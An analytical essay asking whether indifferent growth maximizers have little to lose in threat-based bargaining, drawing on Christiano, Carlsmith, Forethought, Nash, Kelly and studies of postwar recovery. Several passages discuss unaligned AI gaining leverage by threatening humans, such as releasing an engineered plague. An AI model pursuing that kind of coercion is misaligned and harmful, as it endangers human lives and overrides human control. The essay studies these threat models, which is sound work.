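# Do Indifferent Growth Maximizers Have Little to Lose in Coercive Bargaining?

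## What does it mean to say that growth maximizers have little to lose?

Coercive bargaining is negotiation in which at least one side makes threats. A threat here is a declared intention to harm the other side unless it concedes something. Game theorists have modelled such bargaining since the early 1950s. Writers on the long-run effects of AI have returned to it more recently because they expect AI systems to negotiate for people, firms and states that want very different things from the same resources.

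One worry in that literature is that a human-centered principal owns or loves many things that an opponent can threaten, while a growth maximizer has hardly any. In economics, a principal is the person, firm or other party on whose behalf an agent, here an AI, acts. A human-centered principal values particular people, places and ways of life as well as resources, whereas a growth maximizer values only having more resources or expanding faster. The growth maximizer is indifferent to people, nature and culture rather than malicious towards them, because it values them only as means. It would not burn a forest for its own sake, but it would do so to win a concession worth more to it than the resources used up in the burning.

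This can happen even when each side has an equally capable AI that does what its principal wants. In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes an agent's labor from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard supplies the labor, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent cares about. Two sides with equally good guards can still differ in whether they have children to protect.

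*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives a present-day example, a prompt for language-model agents that face coercive scenarios. The prompt tells the agent to maximize expected utility and to work only for its user, who is the target of the threat. If the agent knows nothing about the user's values, it should assume those of a typical human. It should never yield to bluffs or trivial threats and always yield to highly effective ones. An agent that follows these instructions will concede wherever its user is easy to hurt, because it is loyal to that user.

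### Where the worry comes from

The usual starting point is the claim that each side should end up with roughly the share it started with. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagined a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI (AI pursuing goals that humans do not share) controls 1%. He hoped that humans would then end up with at least 99% of the future. Jessica Taylor had already argued for this by symmetry. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, each group should finish with as much as the AI.

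The argument rests on what Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later how to use it. "Stealing" a strategy is a game theory term for doing what the other player would have done. If a growth maximizer's AI finds a profitable investment, the human-centered principal's AI can make the same kind of investment and keep the proceeds for schools or wetlands.

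Threats are harder to copy, because a copied threat works only if its target cares about what is threatened. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden traced the problem to the mathematics of Taylor's argument, which requires games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A threat to destroy value doesn't fit this requirement, because carrying it out leaves less for everybody.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, most of which have nothing to do with threats (such as value drift between generations, or the difficulty of aligning AI at all). Human fragility is the closest to the present question. An AI that serves humans may want to keep them alive, both because they prefer it and because they must be alive to work out what they want and tell the AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips has no such need to protect humans, so it could get ahead by threatening to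 release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. Christiano thought that, in an extreme case, people could put some humans into cold storage and revive them later. He expected that most people would be very unhappy with a world where this was necessary, but he was almost certain it would not come to that.

He then added, in parentheses, that the asymmetry might run the other way, since values held in machines depend on complex infrastructure, which could be "more or less of a liability than humanity's reliance on ecosystems." When both parties have AIs, the human-centered principal's AI also runs on power stations and chip factories, and that principal relies on ecosystems as well. But infrastructure is only a tool for the human-centered principal, whereas for a growth maximizer it is also a large part of what it wants to have. Either party could therefore have more to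 lose, and the post doesn't settle which.

Value-sensitive bargaining is a second kind of failure, in which powerful agents jointly decide what to do with the universe and the result depends on what each can threaten. Even a tiny minority might force an even split by threatening to destroy the world. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this was, but could imagine it being "a big deal."

Christiano was less troubled by recklessness. Agents who do not care whether the world survives can use productive but risky strategies that more careful agents cannot. They can also make commitments that help them in bargaining but risk losing part of the universe. Christiano played this down because extinction seems much easier to cause on purpose than by accident, though he allowed that this depends on current technology and might change. It is also doubtful that a growth maximizer is reckless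 in his sense. A party that wants to own more and expand faster has its capital in the same world as everyone else. It might accept bigger gambles than its opponent, but it still cares whether there is anything left to own.

He himself concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to work with. He also pointed out that a majority doesn't need to copy a minority's threats, since it can often just stop the minority from acting. That reply applies to a human-centered coalition that holds most of the power, but it applies much less to one principal facing one growth maximizer of about the same size.

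Carlsmith was more pessimistic about the assumption. His main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer gathers resources to make something with them, so it would rather not waste them. It and a utilitarian could therefore both gain by agreeing to slow a destructive race. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and they would refuse an agreement to stop because they like the burning itself.

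Most of this concerns competition rather than coercion. In Carlsmith's example, locusts win by being faster and need not threaten anybody. They may still be vulnerable to threats themselves. No one can persuade a locust that burning a galaxy is a waste, but it presumably prefers burning two galaxies to burning one, so an opponent able to deny it the second has something to bargain with. The talk bears on coercion only in a sentence or two about "unique vulnerabilities", which Carlsmith listed among further ways for strategy-stealing to fail. Good values may require protecting frail biological humans, while rival values may not.

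The fullest statement about threats comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people with different moral views could reach a very good future through trade. They are hopeful, but threats are one of their main reservations. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

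The example works because Alice is indifferent to animal suffering. If she hated it too, carrying out the threat would also hurt her. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries a threat out. If someone does carry one out, a small amount of destruction may do disproportionate damage, because on many moral views bads weigh more than goods, and some bads may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

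They acknowledge having little support for this. They say that public writing on threats is very limited, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely, and that they "have not particularly dug into this issue." The other two sources also offer little support. All three describe what a person who cares about people and animals can lose. Only Christiano considers what the machine side can lose, in a parenthesis about infrastructure, and he leaves the question open. The claim that growth maximizers have little to lose is therefore inferred from only one side of the comparison. It may still be right, but someone has to examine what growth maximizers can lose.

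### What a threat does to a bargain

A simple model can clarify what "little" could mean. Two parties have 100 units of some resource to divide. Each has linear utility, meaning it values every unit equally, so 60 units are worth twice as much to it as 30. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal, is zero for both.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed that rational bargainers will settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach no deal. Economists now call this the Nash bargaining solution. If two parties divide 100 units of gain and one gets x, the product is x(100 − x). A 90/10 split gives 900, a 60/40 split gives 2,400, and a 50/50 split gives the maximum, 2,500, so they split the gains evenly.

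Nash derived the product from a few conditions: the parties do not settle on a deal if both would prefer another available one, a symmetrical situation has a symmetrical outcome, and removing deals the parties would not have chosen does not change the one they choose. He also assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

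The 1950 model has no threats in it. Nash confined it to cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where threats play a role. A threat enters the example through the disagreement point. Suppose that the first party can burn a forest belonging to the second if talks fail. The second party would give up 40 units to save the forest. Burning it would cost the first party 10, and this is its execution cost: what a side loses by carrying out its own threat. With no deal, the first party now ends up at −10 and the second at −40. The product to maximize becomes

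(x + 10)(100 − x + 40),

which is largest at x = 65. The threatener gets 65 and the forest's owner gets 35. Compared with a world without threats, the owner has handed over 15 units, and this is the transfer. In general, if the threatened harm is h and the execution cost is c, the transfer is (h − c)/2 until the threatener has the whole 100.

The threatener never burns the forest, but the owner ends up poorer because both sides know what would have happened otherwise. This calculation assumes that the owner believes the threat. Once talks have failed, burning the forest leaves the threatener 10 worse off and gains it nothing, so it needs some way to commit itself beforehand. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats succeed, treats such credible commitment as a requirement for extortion. It also gives some rough conditions under which extortion works well. One is that the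 threatener can gain much more than it can lose, which is why having little to lose matters for leverage.

In the model, the Nash solution depends on how much of the resource under negotiation each party would give up to avoid the harm. Caring more intensely about everything does not make the human-centered principal lose. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten makes the Nash product ten times as large for every possible deal, so the best deal stays the same.

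Measured this way, the asymmetry lies in how much an opponent must destroy to do a given amount of harm. A forest with a market price of 5 may be worth 40 to someone who grew up beside it, or more than the whole 100 if she regards it as a fragile good, something valued that nobody can replace once it is gone. An opponent can therefore do her a great deal of harm by destroying something cheap. A growth maximizer has no such sentimental attachments, and values a warehouse at roughly what the warehouse adds to its resources and growth. To do it 40 units of harm, an opponent has to destroy or hold up about 40 units' worth of capital. That may be difficult or expensive, but the growth maximizer still has capital to lose.

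### Three readings of "little to lose"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and people who use it tend to slide between them:

- Nothing the growth maximizer values can be taken from it.
- The growth maximizer can lose things, but nothing it loses is irreplaceable.
- The growth maximizer can lose everything, but no outcome is worse for it than owning nothing.

If nothing can be taken from the growth maximizer, the human-centered principal has no effective counter-threat (a threat to harm the threatener in return). Whatever the principal does, the growth maximizer's payoff at the disagreement point falls only by what it loses in carrying out its own threat. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, since a single thing that the growth maximizer values and its opponent can reach would disprove it. Testing the claim requires identifying what each kind of growth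 maximizer values and whether anyone else can reach it.

A growth maximizer that loses a data center can eventually rebuild, and the new one will be just as good. The human-centered principal can't replace a species or a grandmother this way. But rebuilding uses resources that would otherwise have gone into expansion, and it takes time, during which the growth maximizer is smaller than it would have been. Whether it has little to lose depends on how large that loss is for a party that cares only about size and speed. The loss could be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast capital grows and whether a temporary setback ever fades.

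Owning nothing is the worst case for a growth maximizer, so once it has no resources, nobody can threaten it with anything further. The human-centered principal can be threatened with more than the loss of her resources, because she may think that the torture of the people she loves is worse than poverty and worse than their deaths. In the example above, suppose she would give up 500 units to prevent some atrocity, and the threatener would still lose only 10 units by committing it. The formula then gives a transfer of 245, far more than her half of the 100, so the threatener takes all of her half and could demand other property as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill's remarks about bads outweighing goods are strongest in cases like this.

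Yet a growth maximizer with a floor at zero can still have a lot to lose. If it owns 1,000 units and its opponent could destroy 900 of them, it has 900 units to lose. If the floor is the only thing protecting it, it is hardest to deter when it is poor and gets easier to deter as it grows, at least as long as its opponents can still reach what it owns. The test here is therefore how far the growth maximizer would fall from its current position compared with how far below zero it could push the human-centered principal. Figures on rebuilding times would not settle that comparison, just as proof that capital is within reach would not show how much its owner minds losing it.

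## What does a growth maximizer value that could be taken from it?

A growth maximizer can lose capital, for example when an opponent bombs a chip factory or corrupts the software that runs it. It can lose time, because a blockade or a court order can delay construction without damaging any machines. It can lose room to expand if others close off land or, in the very distant futures Carlsmith discusses, whole galaxies. It can also lose trading partners. And it can lose control of its assets if a government seizes them or the AI that manages them starts to work for somebody else, in which case the factories keep running but the growth maximizer no longer owns what they make.

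Opponents can therefore hurt a growth maximizer through destruction, delay or exclusion (keeping it out of places, markets or its own property). How much each hurts depends on exactly what it maximizes, since "growth" can mean several things.

The value of a trading partner depends mostly on how much its wants differ from one's own. Forethought expects little mutual gain from trade between two owners who each value every extra unit of resources as much as the last, since each would rather use the unit itself. Gains can be enormous when the two sides want different things. In Forethought's example, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and can have it in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, takes all the other galaxies. Both groups get nearly everything they want. A growth maximizer could take the utilitarians' place in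 that deal, so its best trading partner may be a human-centered principal who would give up distant galaxies for little in return.

### Owners who never have enough

Suppose a growth maximizer owns 1,000 units and has linear utility. It loses as much utility falling from 1,000 to 900 as it does falling from 200 to 100, so being wealthy doesn't soften its losses. Now suppose a human-centered owner also has 1,000 units, and 300 of them pay for everything she really cares about, such as her household and the upkeep of a forest. If each lost 500 units, the growth maximizer would lose half of all it values, while she would give up some luxuries. She would start to suffer badly only when her losses cut into those 300 units.

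If opponents could threaten only spare capital, a rich human-centered owner would be harder to hurt than a growth maximizer. She is exposed because they can instead threaten other things she values, such as a forest.

Human wants may not level off in this way. Forethought accepts that people's self-interested wants usually show quickly diminishing returns, but points out that somebody might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. By its figures, billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth will not make people much more altruistic. It is also a reason to doubt that people stop wanting more capital once they have all they need, though a billionaire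 may keep a fortune for many reasons. A very rich human-centered owner could therefore have a forest to protect and still value her next unit of capital as a growth maximizer would.

### Paperclips and locusts

Carlsmith's paperclip maximizer wants the largest possible stock of resources at the end, so it loses most from exclusion. If others permanently keep it out of half the galaxies it could have reached, it ends up with roughly half as many paperclips and cannot make up the difference later. It loses from destruction to the extent that it cannot rebuild in time. It may lose almost nothing from delay if it can wait as long as it likes and nobody else is taking the resources.

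A growth maximizer usually has competitors for the resources it wants. Comments under Carlsmith's talk raise the possibility of a race to launch space probes, which would put people who stop to reflect at a disadvantage. One comment also puts the chance that defense beats attack in space at perhaps 80%. If there is such a race and defense does beat attack, whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and a paperclip maximizer that starts late loses the galaxies that others reach before it. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about defense in space.

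Delay hurts locusts most because speed is what they want. Carlsmith points out that they love building weapons as much as burning resources, so an opponent cannot get concessions from them by offering to end an arms race. Enforced limits would work better. He lists limits on space colonization, reproduction, technological progress and military power as ways to stop locusts from winning. Each would be a heavy loss to a locust, but the amount of control they would require frightens him.

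It is less clear whether seizing a locust's ships would hurt it. Carlsmith suggests that some competitors may care little about value drift (changes in what their successors want) and so avoid using resources to prevent it. If a locust wants expansion by anyone, it loses nothing when another locust takes over its fleet, but if it wants its own holdings to expand, it loses the whole fleet. Carlsmith doesn't say in the talk which of these a locust wants.

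Carlsmith also conceded to a questioner that locusts are a "weird edge case" and that choosing them as the rival was a little unfair. Another questioner pointed out that there are no full locusts today, so people will meet half-locusts first. Carlsmith replied that his points about constraining competition would still apply by degrees. The difference matters for coercion, though, because a half-locust also values something other than expansion, which an opponent may be able to threaten too.

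### Owners who want a larger share

Some owners care about having more than others do. Forethought mentions people who might want more galactic-scale art installations than their cosmic rival. Suppose a growth maximizer of this sort owns 600 units and everyone else together owns 400, so its share is 60%. A war that destroys half of everything leaves it with 300 units out of 500, which is still 60%, so it has lost nothing it cares about. But a strike that destroys 300 of its own units and nothing else leaves it with 300 out of 700, or 43%.

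An owner that stops growing while others continue suffers the same damage. If everyone else's holdings double, it has 600 units out of 1,400, which is again 43%. A worldwide freeze on growth would leave its share unchanged. Threats to ruin everyone therefore have no force against this owner, and an opponent has to be able to harm or delay it alone. Even targeted harm or delay has little effect once the owner dominates. If it owns 990 units out of 1,000 and loses half of them, its share only falls from 99% to 98%.

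A growth maximizer that values only its share of total resources gains nothing from trade that makes everyone 10% richer. Unlike an agent that just wants more resources, it has a motive to harm others, because its share grows when they lose. It may even benefit from carrying out its threats.

### The long-run growth rate

An owner might instead want its wealth to grow at the highest possible average rate. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what this requires. His gambler receives tips about ball games over a noisy wire. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q, and the gambler can bet on it at even odds. If he stakes a fraction f of his capital every time, a win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Starting from V₀, after N bets with W wins and L losses he has

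V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

The growth rate per bet is the logarithm of V/V₀ divided by N:

G = (W/N) log(1 + f) + (L/N) log(1 − f).

With logarithms to base 2, G = 1 means that capital doubles with every bet. As N grows, the law of large numbers takes W/N to q and L/N to p, so that

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f).

This is the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies his wealth. The gambler should therefore maximize the expected logarithm of his wealth at each bet to get the highest long-run growth rate. The logarithm comes in because reinvested gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Kelly stressed that it has nothing to do with how the gambler feels about money. Setting the derivative of the expected logarithm to zero gives q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), so the best stake is f = q − p, or 2q − 1.

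For a bet that wins 60% of the time at even odds, staking 20% of capital maximizes growth. The table shows what happens to 100 units of capital after 100 such bets.

| Stake each time | Expected wealth | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 724 | 450 |
| 20% | 5,050 | 749 |
| 40% | 220,000 | 78 |
| 50% | 1.4 million | 3 |
| 100% | 8.3 billion | 0 |

The more a gambler stakes on each bet, the higher his expected wealth, but most of that expected wealth comes from runs that hardly ever happen. If he stakes everything each time, he has money left after a hundred bets only if he wins them all, which has a chance of about 1 in 15 sextillion (15 followed by 21 zeros). Kelly remarked that a high expected value would be little comfort to such a gambler, who is certain to go broke if he keeps playing.

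An owner who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth treats total ruin as infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Even a small chance of ruin therefore outweighs any prize. By contrast, a paperclip maximizer with 1,000 units and linear utility treats a 1% chance of ruin as an expected loss of 10 units, and it would stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling its holdings.

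These attitudes don't converge when the owner plans further ahead. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies investors who choose a policy once and let their wealth compound over a long period. Investors less risk-averse than a logarithmic investor end up planning for extremely rare booms, while more risk-averse investors plan for extremely rare slumps. Only the logarithmic investor plans for the typical run of good and bad years. A linear growth maximizer is thus likely to take gambles that almost surely fail, and a small risk of total destruction is a weak threat against it.

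Maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth at some date differs from caring only about the long-run growth rate. Kelly's G is a limit over infinitely many bets. An owner who loses 90% of their capital tomorrow loses about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), but this happens only once, so its effect on the average growth per bet approaches zero as the number of bets increases. The effect of a hundred-year delay vanishes in the same way. Eden and colleagues note a similar property of their own long-run measure: two plans score the same if one always yields, say, twice as much wealth as the other, though at any given date the investor would prefer the richer one.

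So an owner who literally cares about the infinite long run loses nothing from partial destruction or temporary delay, as long as it can resume growing at the old rate. It would mind total ruin. It would also mind permanent exclusion, since a ceiling on its size reduces its long-run growth rate to zero however much it owns. But an owner who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth at a given date counts the 3.3 doublings in full.

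### Does a growth maximizer have to follow Kelly's rule?

Kelly showed that, with probability one, a gambler who uses his stake will eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed stake, and stay ahead. According to Ross (1999), this result led some people to suggest that any other choice would be irrational. The economist Paul Samuelson (1971) rejected that inference in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*. If an investor's utility is not logarithmic, Kelly's rule does not maximize her expected utility, however long she plays. An investor with linear utility is not mistaken to prefer the last row of the table. In a 1979 essay, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson granted that an investor who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than he will, but he didn't accept that this gave him a reason to abandon his own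 taste for risk.

Kelly's defenders have largely conceded this. Ziemba's *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) recommends the rule for many practical purposes but agrees that it maximizes only logarithmic utility. The paper also shows that the rule doesn't guarantee a good result. In its simulation, an investor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was 17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum, but the worst run ended with 18, a loss of over 98%.

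*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends the logarithm as the average growth of wealth over time rather than as a taste, and warns that people can use an arbitrary utility function to justify reckless behavior. That seems a fair warning to a person deciding how to invest, but it doesn't show that an AI with linear utility has made an error. Samuelson's objection therefore stands, and rationality alone does not make a growth maximizer fear ruin.

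Competition might produce growth maximizers by eliminating owners who don't maximize growth. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) summarize their 1992 result about traders whose dealings set the prices of assets. Each trader follows one rule for how much to save and another for how to invest the savings. If one trader's rules always give him the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, he eventually owns everything. A trader achieves the highest rate by saving at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else and dividing his savings among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. An investor with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience behaves this way. Rational investors with other preferences can lose out to traders who aren't rational.

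This would suggest that the growth maximizers left after a long period of competition will be extremely averse to ruin, but the result doesn't hold in every market. Blume and Easley report later work on traders who all maximize expected utility in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome. If the economy's total resources are also bounded, survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, and not on attitudes to risk. In incomplete markets, even traders with correct beliefs can disappear, because overoptimistic rivals bid up asset prices and the better-informed traders respond by saving less. Market selection is therefore weak evidence that surviving growth maximizers will have logarithmic utility. It is better evidence that they will be patient, but human-centered owners can be patient too. Forethought notes that people with impartial, altruistic views may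 save more than others because they want to help people later.

### Which growth maximizers have little to lose?

All of these owners have something to lose. An owner who cares only about its growth rate in the infinite long run comes closest to having nothing to lose, because any setback it can recover from doesn't change that rate. A share maximizer also has little to lose if its opponents can only threaten everyone at once, or if it already owns nearly everything. Locusts don't mind waste or arms races, but they would lose a great deal from delay.

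A paperclip maximizer has all its capital to lose, and it minds the loss of every unit equally. An owner that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth at some date has even more reason to fear an opponent who could wipe it out. Firms and AI systems that plan for actual dates probably resemble these two more than they resemble an owner that plans for an infinite horizon. If so, whether they have little to lose depends on how much capital an opponent could take from them or how long it could delay them.

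## How much does losing capital or time cost a growth maximizer?

For an owner that reinvests everything it earns, lost capital and lost time are two measures of the same damage. Suppose its capital grows at a constant rate g, so that K units today become Ke^(gt) units after t years. If an opponent destroys a fraction f of the capital, (1 − f)K remains. This grows back to K when (1 − f)e^(gt) = 1, and solving for t gives the setback:

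t = −ln(1 − f)/g.

At every later date, the owner has the capital it would otherwise have had t years earlier. Capital doubles every (ln 2)/g years, so losing half of it sets the owner back exactly one doubling time, and losing 90% sets it back about 3.3 doubling times.

| Capital destroyed | Doublings lost | Setback if capital doubles every year | Setback if capital grows at a rate of 0.05 a year |
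| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.15 | 8 weeks | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 14 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 46 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 92 years |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 years | 138 years |

A delay can also be converted into an equivalent loss of capital. An owner that normally grows at rate g but cannot grow for d years ends up with a fraction e^(−gd) of what it would have had. A one-year standstill is therefore as bad as losing half its factories for an owner that doubles its capital every year, and as bad as losing about 5% of them for one that grows at 5% a year. So the faster an owner grows, the fewer years it needs to recover from a bombing and the more capital it loses to a blockade.

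Rapid growth does not reduce what an opponent can demand from a growth maximizer. A fast-growing owner quickly regains its old size after a loss, but any capital it concedes to avoid an attack would have grown just as quickly. If it is otherwise certain to lose half its capital, it does better to hand over anything less than half, because it will then be richer at every later date. This is true at any growth rate and for both linear and logarithmic utility, which differ only in how they treat risk.

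All this assumes that the surviving capital grows at the same rate as before. It may grow more slowly if an opponent destroys the one power station that everything else needs, or if suppliers cannot make replacement chips fast enough. It may also grow faster, as some economies have after being bombed.

### Falling behind a rival

Suppose two rivals own 100 units of capital each and grow at the same rate. If one loses half its capital, it has 50 of the remaining 150 units, so its share falls from a half to a third and stays there because both keep growing at the same rate. To prevent this, an owner who cares only about its share would hand its rival at most 33 units. The rival gains those units, so the owner would be left with 67 out of 200, which is also about a third. An owner who cares about absolute size would hand over up to 50.

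The split changes over time if the two sides grow at different rates. If the damaged side doubles every year and its rival every two years, both have 200 units after two years. Without the attack, the faster side would have had 400 units by then, or 67% of the total. After ten years, it has 94% of the total instead of 97%. It still has only half the capital it would have had without the attack, but its share is almost the same because the faster side ends up with nearly everything in both cases.

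Damage can also get worse with time. A comment under *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about space settlement, describes an argument about super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as an economy gets bigger. An actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade would then gain an ever larger fraction of world output. Suppose that each side's growth rate is proportional to its own size. After the attack, the rival with 100 units initially grows twice as fast as the one with 50. The smaller side's share of the total falls to 25% by the time the larger side has doubled, and to 8% by the time the larger side has grown tenfold. Under these conditions, an early attack does far more harm than the immediate loss of capital.

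### How quickly have bombed places recovered?

Economic models differ on what follows heavy destruction. As Miguel and Roland (2011) explain in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, the standard growth model predicts that if war destroys capital but not technology, the economy accumulates capital unusually fast until it is back where it would have been. Models with a poverty trap predict that destruction can leave a region too poor to save and invest, so that it never catches up. The setback formula lies between these two, since the damaged owner keeps growing but never returns to its old path.

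*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein 2002) tests whether Japanese cities recovered after the Second World War. American bombers attacked 66 cities, and the median target lost about half its built-up area. About 80% of the cities in the sample had almost no damage, which provided a large comparison group for the damaged ones.

Davis and Weinstein examined whether the cities that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 grew faster afterwards. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of each city's wartime change in size that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head. Across 303 cities, they estimated how growth from 1947 to 1960 depended on that predicted change. A coefficient of 0 would mean the damage was permanent, and −1 would mean cities had fully regained their relative size. The estimate was −1.05. After controlling for prewar growth,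 it was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. The typical city therefore regained its relative size within about 15 to 20 years.

Returning refugees are a better explanation for the recovery of Japan's bombed cities than government money, since in most of these cities far more people fled than died. Government money does not seem to explain the recovery, because reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of the 55% to 96% population growth in Tokyo, Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Osaka between 1947 and 1960. But the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's population, and the city also returned to its prewar trend, a little later than the others. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, Hiroshima's flattened center was its main business hub again within five years, and the location's observed advantages do not explain why. In a follow-up study,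 *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained their share of manufacturing and even the particular industries they had before.

Vietnam was a harsher test, because it was much poorer than Japan and American forces dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as were dropped in the whole Second World War. Miguel and Roland compared 584 districts using American military records. About 70% of the ordnance fell on a tenth of the districts. In Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

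Comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts directly could mislead if American planners had targeted districts that were already poor. Miguel and Roland therefore used distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily each district was bombed. Foreign powers had drawn that line in Geneva in 1954, so its exact position had little to do with local economic prospects. They estimated that going from no bombing to the average intensity raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 41%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5, so the data are consistent with no effect. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster, and by 2002 they were about level with the rest.

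These figures are from the original article, which placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. Miguel and Roland (2023) report in *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* that correcting this error changed their estimates only modestly and left the main findings largely intact.

Both studies compare places within one country, so neither can detect a loss that all those places shared. If the war had set every Japanese city back by ten years, their relative sizes would have stayed the same. Miguel and Roland acknowledge this limit and note that in 2005 income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand. They think Vietnam might be much richer today without the war, though they call this speculative because the countries differ in many other ways. They also found signs that the state had invested extra money in heavily bombed regions, which is help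 an isolated owner would not have.

Recovery isn't universal either. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the legacy of American bombing to slower growth in Laos, which is still one of the world's poorest countries. Tokyo recovered as a city, but *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes slightly worse social and economic outcomes that persisted locally for decades after the firebombing.

A more basic problem with applying this evidence to a growth maximizer is that a place can recover when its former owners do not. If bombs destroy a factory in Osaka, somebody else may build a new one on the site because the harbor and the customers are still there. The city is then as productive as before, but the first owner has still lost a factory. She can invest what she has left at the same rate of return as everyone else, so she stays behind them by the same proportion. The setback formula describes her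 better than the Japanese data do. Those data are more relevant to a growth maximizer that owns most of an economy, since it would itself collect the high returns on rebuilding.

### Buildings, people and purpose-built equipment

The type of capital also matters. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of facilities on German and Austrian universities. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of the physical capital temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, likewise attribute most of the wartime fall in Ukrainian research output to the loss of people rather than facilities.

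Losing equipment alone can reduce research output for decades. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred accidents, crimes and natural disasters that damaged laboratories without hurting anyone. They matched each affected laboratory head with a similar scientist elsewhere, 488 people in all. The affected scientists published 16% less on average than their matches, or 18% less when publications were weighted by impact. Their output showed no sign of recovery twenty years later.

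Scientists suffered lasting losses when they lost things they had made themselves, such as special instruments or animal strains. After a 2002 fire in Santa Cruz, one researcher said the laboratory's genetic strains had taken 14 years to develop and might take as long to replace. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy recovered within about two years, and those in very old laboratories became more productive. Baruffaldi and Gaessler suggest that Waldinger found a full recovery because he studied whole departments, which can renovate or hire new scientists. They also caution that heads of older laboratories may differ in seniority or access to resources, so the age of the equipment may not be the whole explanation.

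A growth maximizer could lose purpose-built tools or skilled staff in the same way, and might need years to replace them. The damage can therefore exceed the price of what an opponent destroys. Storing copies of designs and software in several places would reduce this risk, but would not protect people or machines that no one can copy.

### Delay on a cosmic scale

A ten-year setback may matter very little to an owner that wants as much as possible in the very distant future, even if it sounds serious to a firm. Christiano compared delays of decades with the millions of millennia that could follow them.

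Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that such losses are enormous in absolute terms but small relative to the whole. He considered a civilization spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The civilization could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, every second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ potential lives. Even counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, he estimated a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

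Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should care more about avoiding extinction than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. This implies that one year of delay loses less than a billionth of what is possible.

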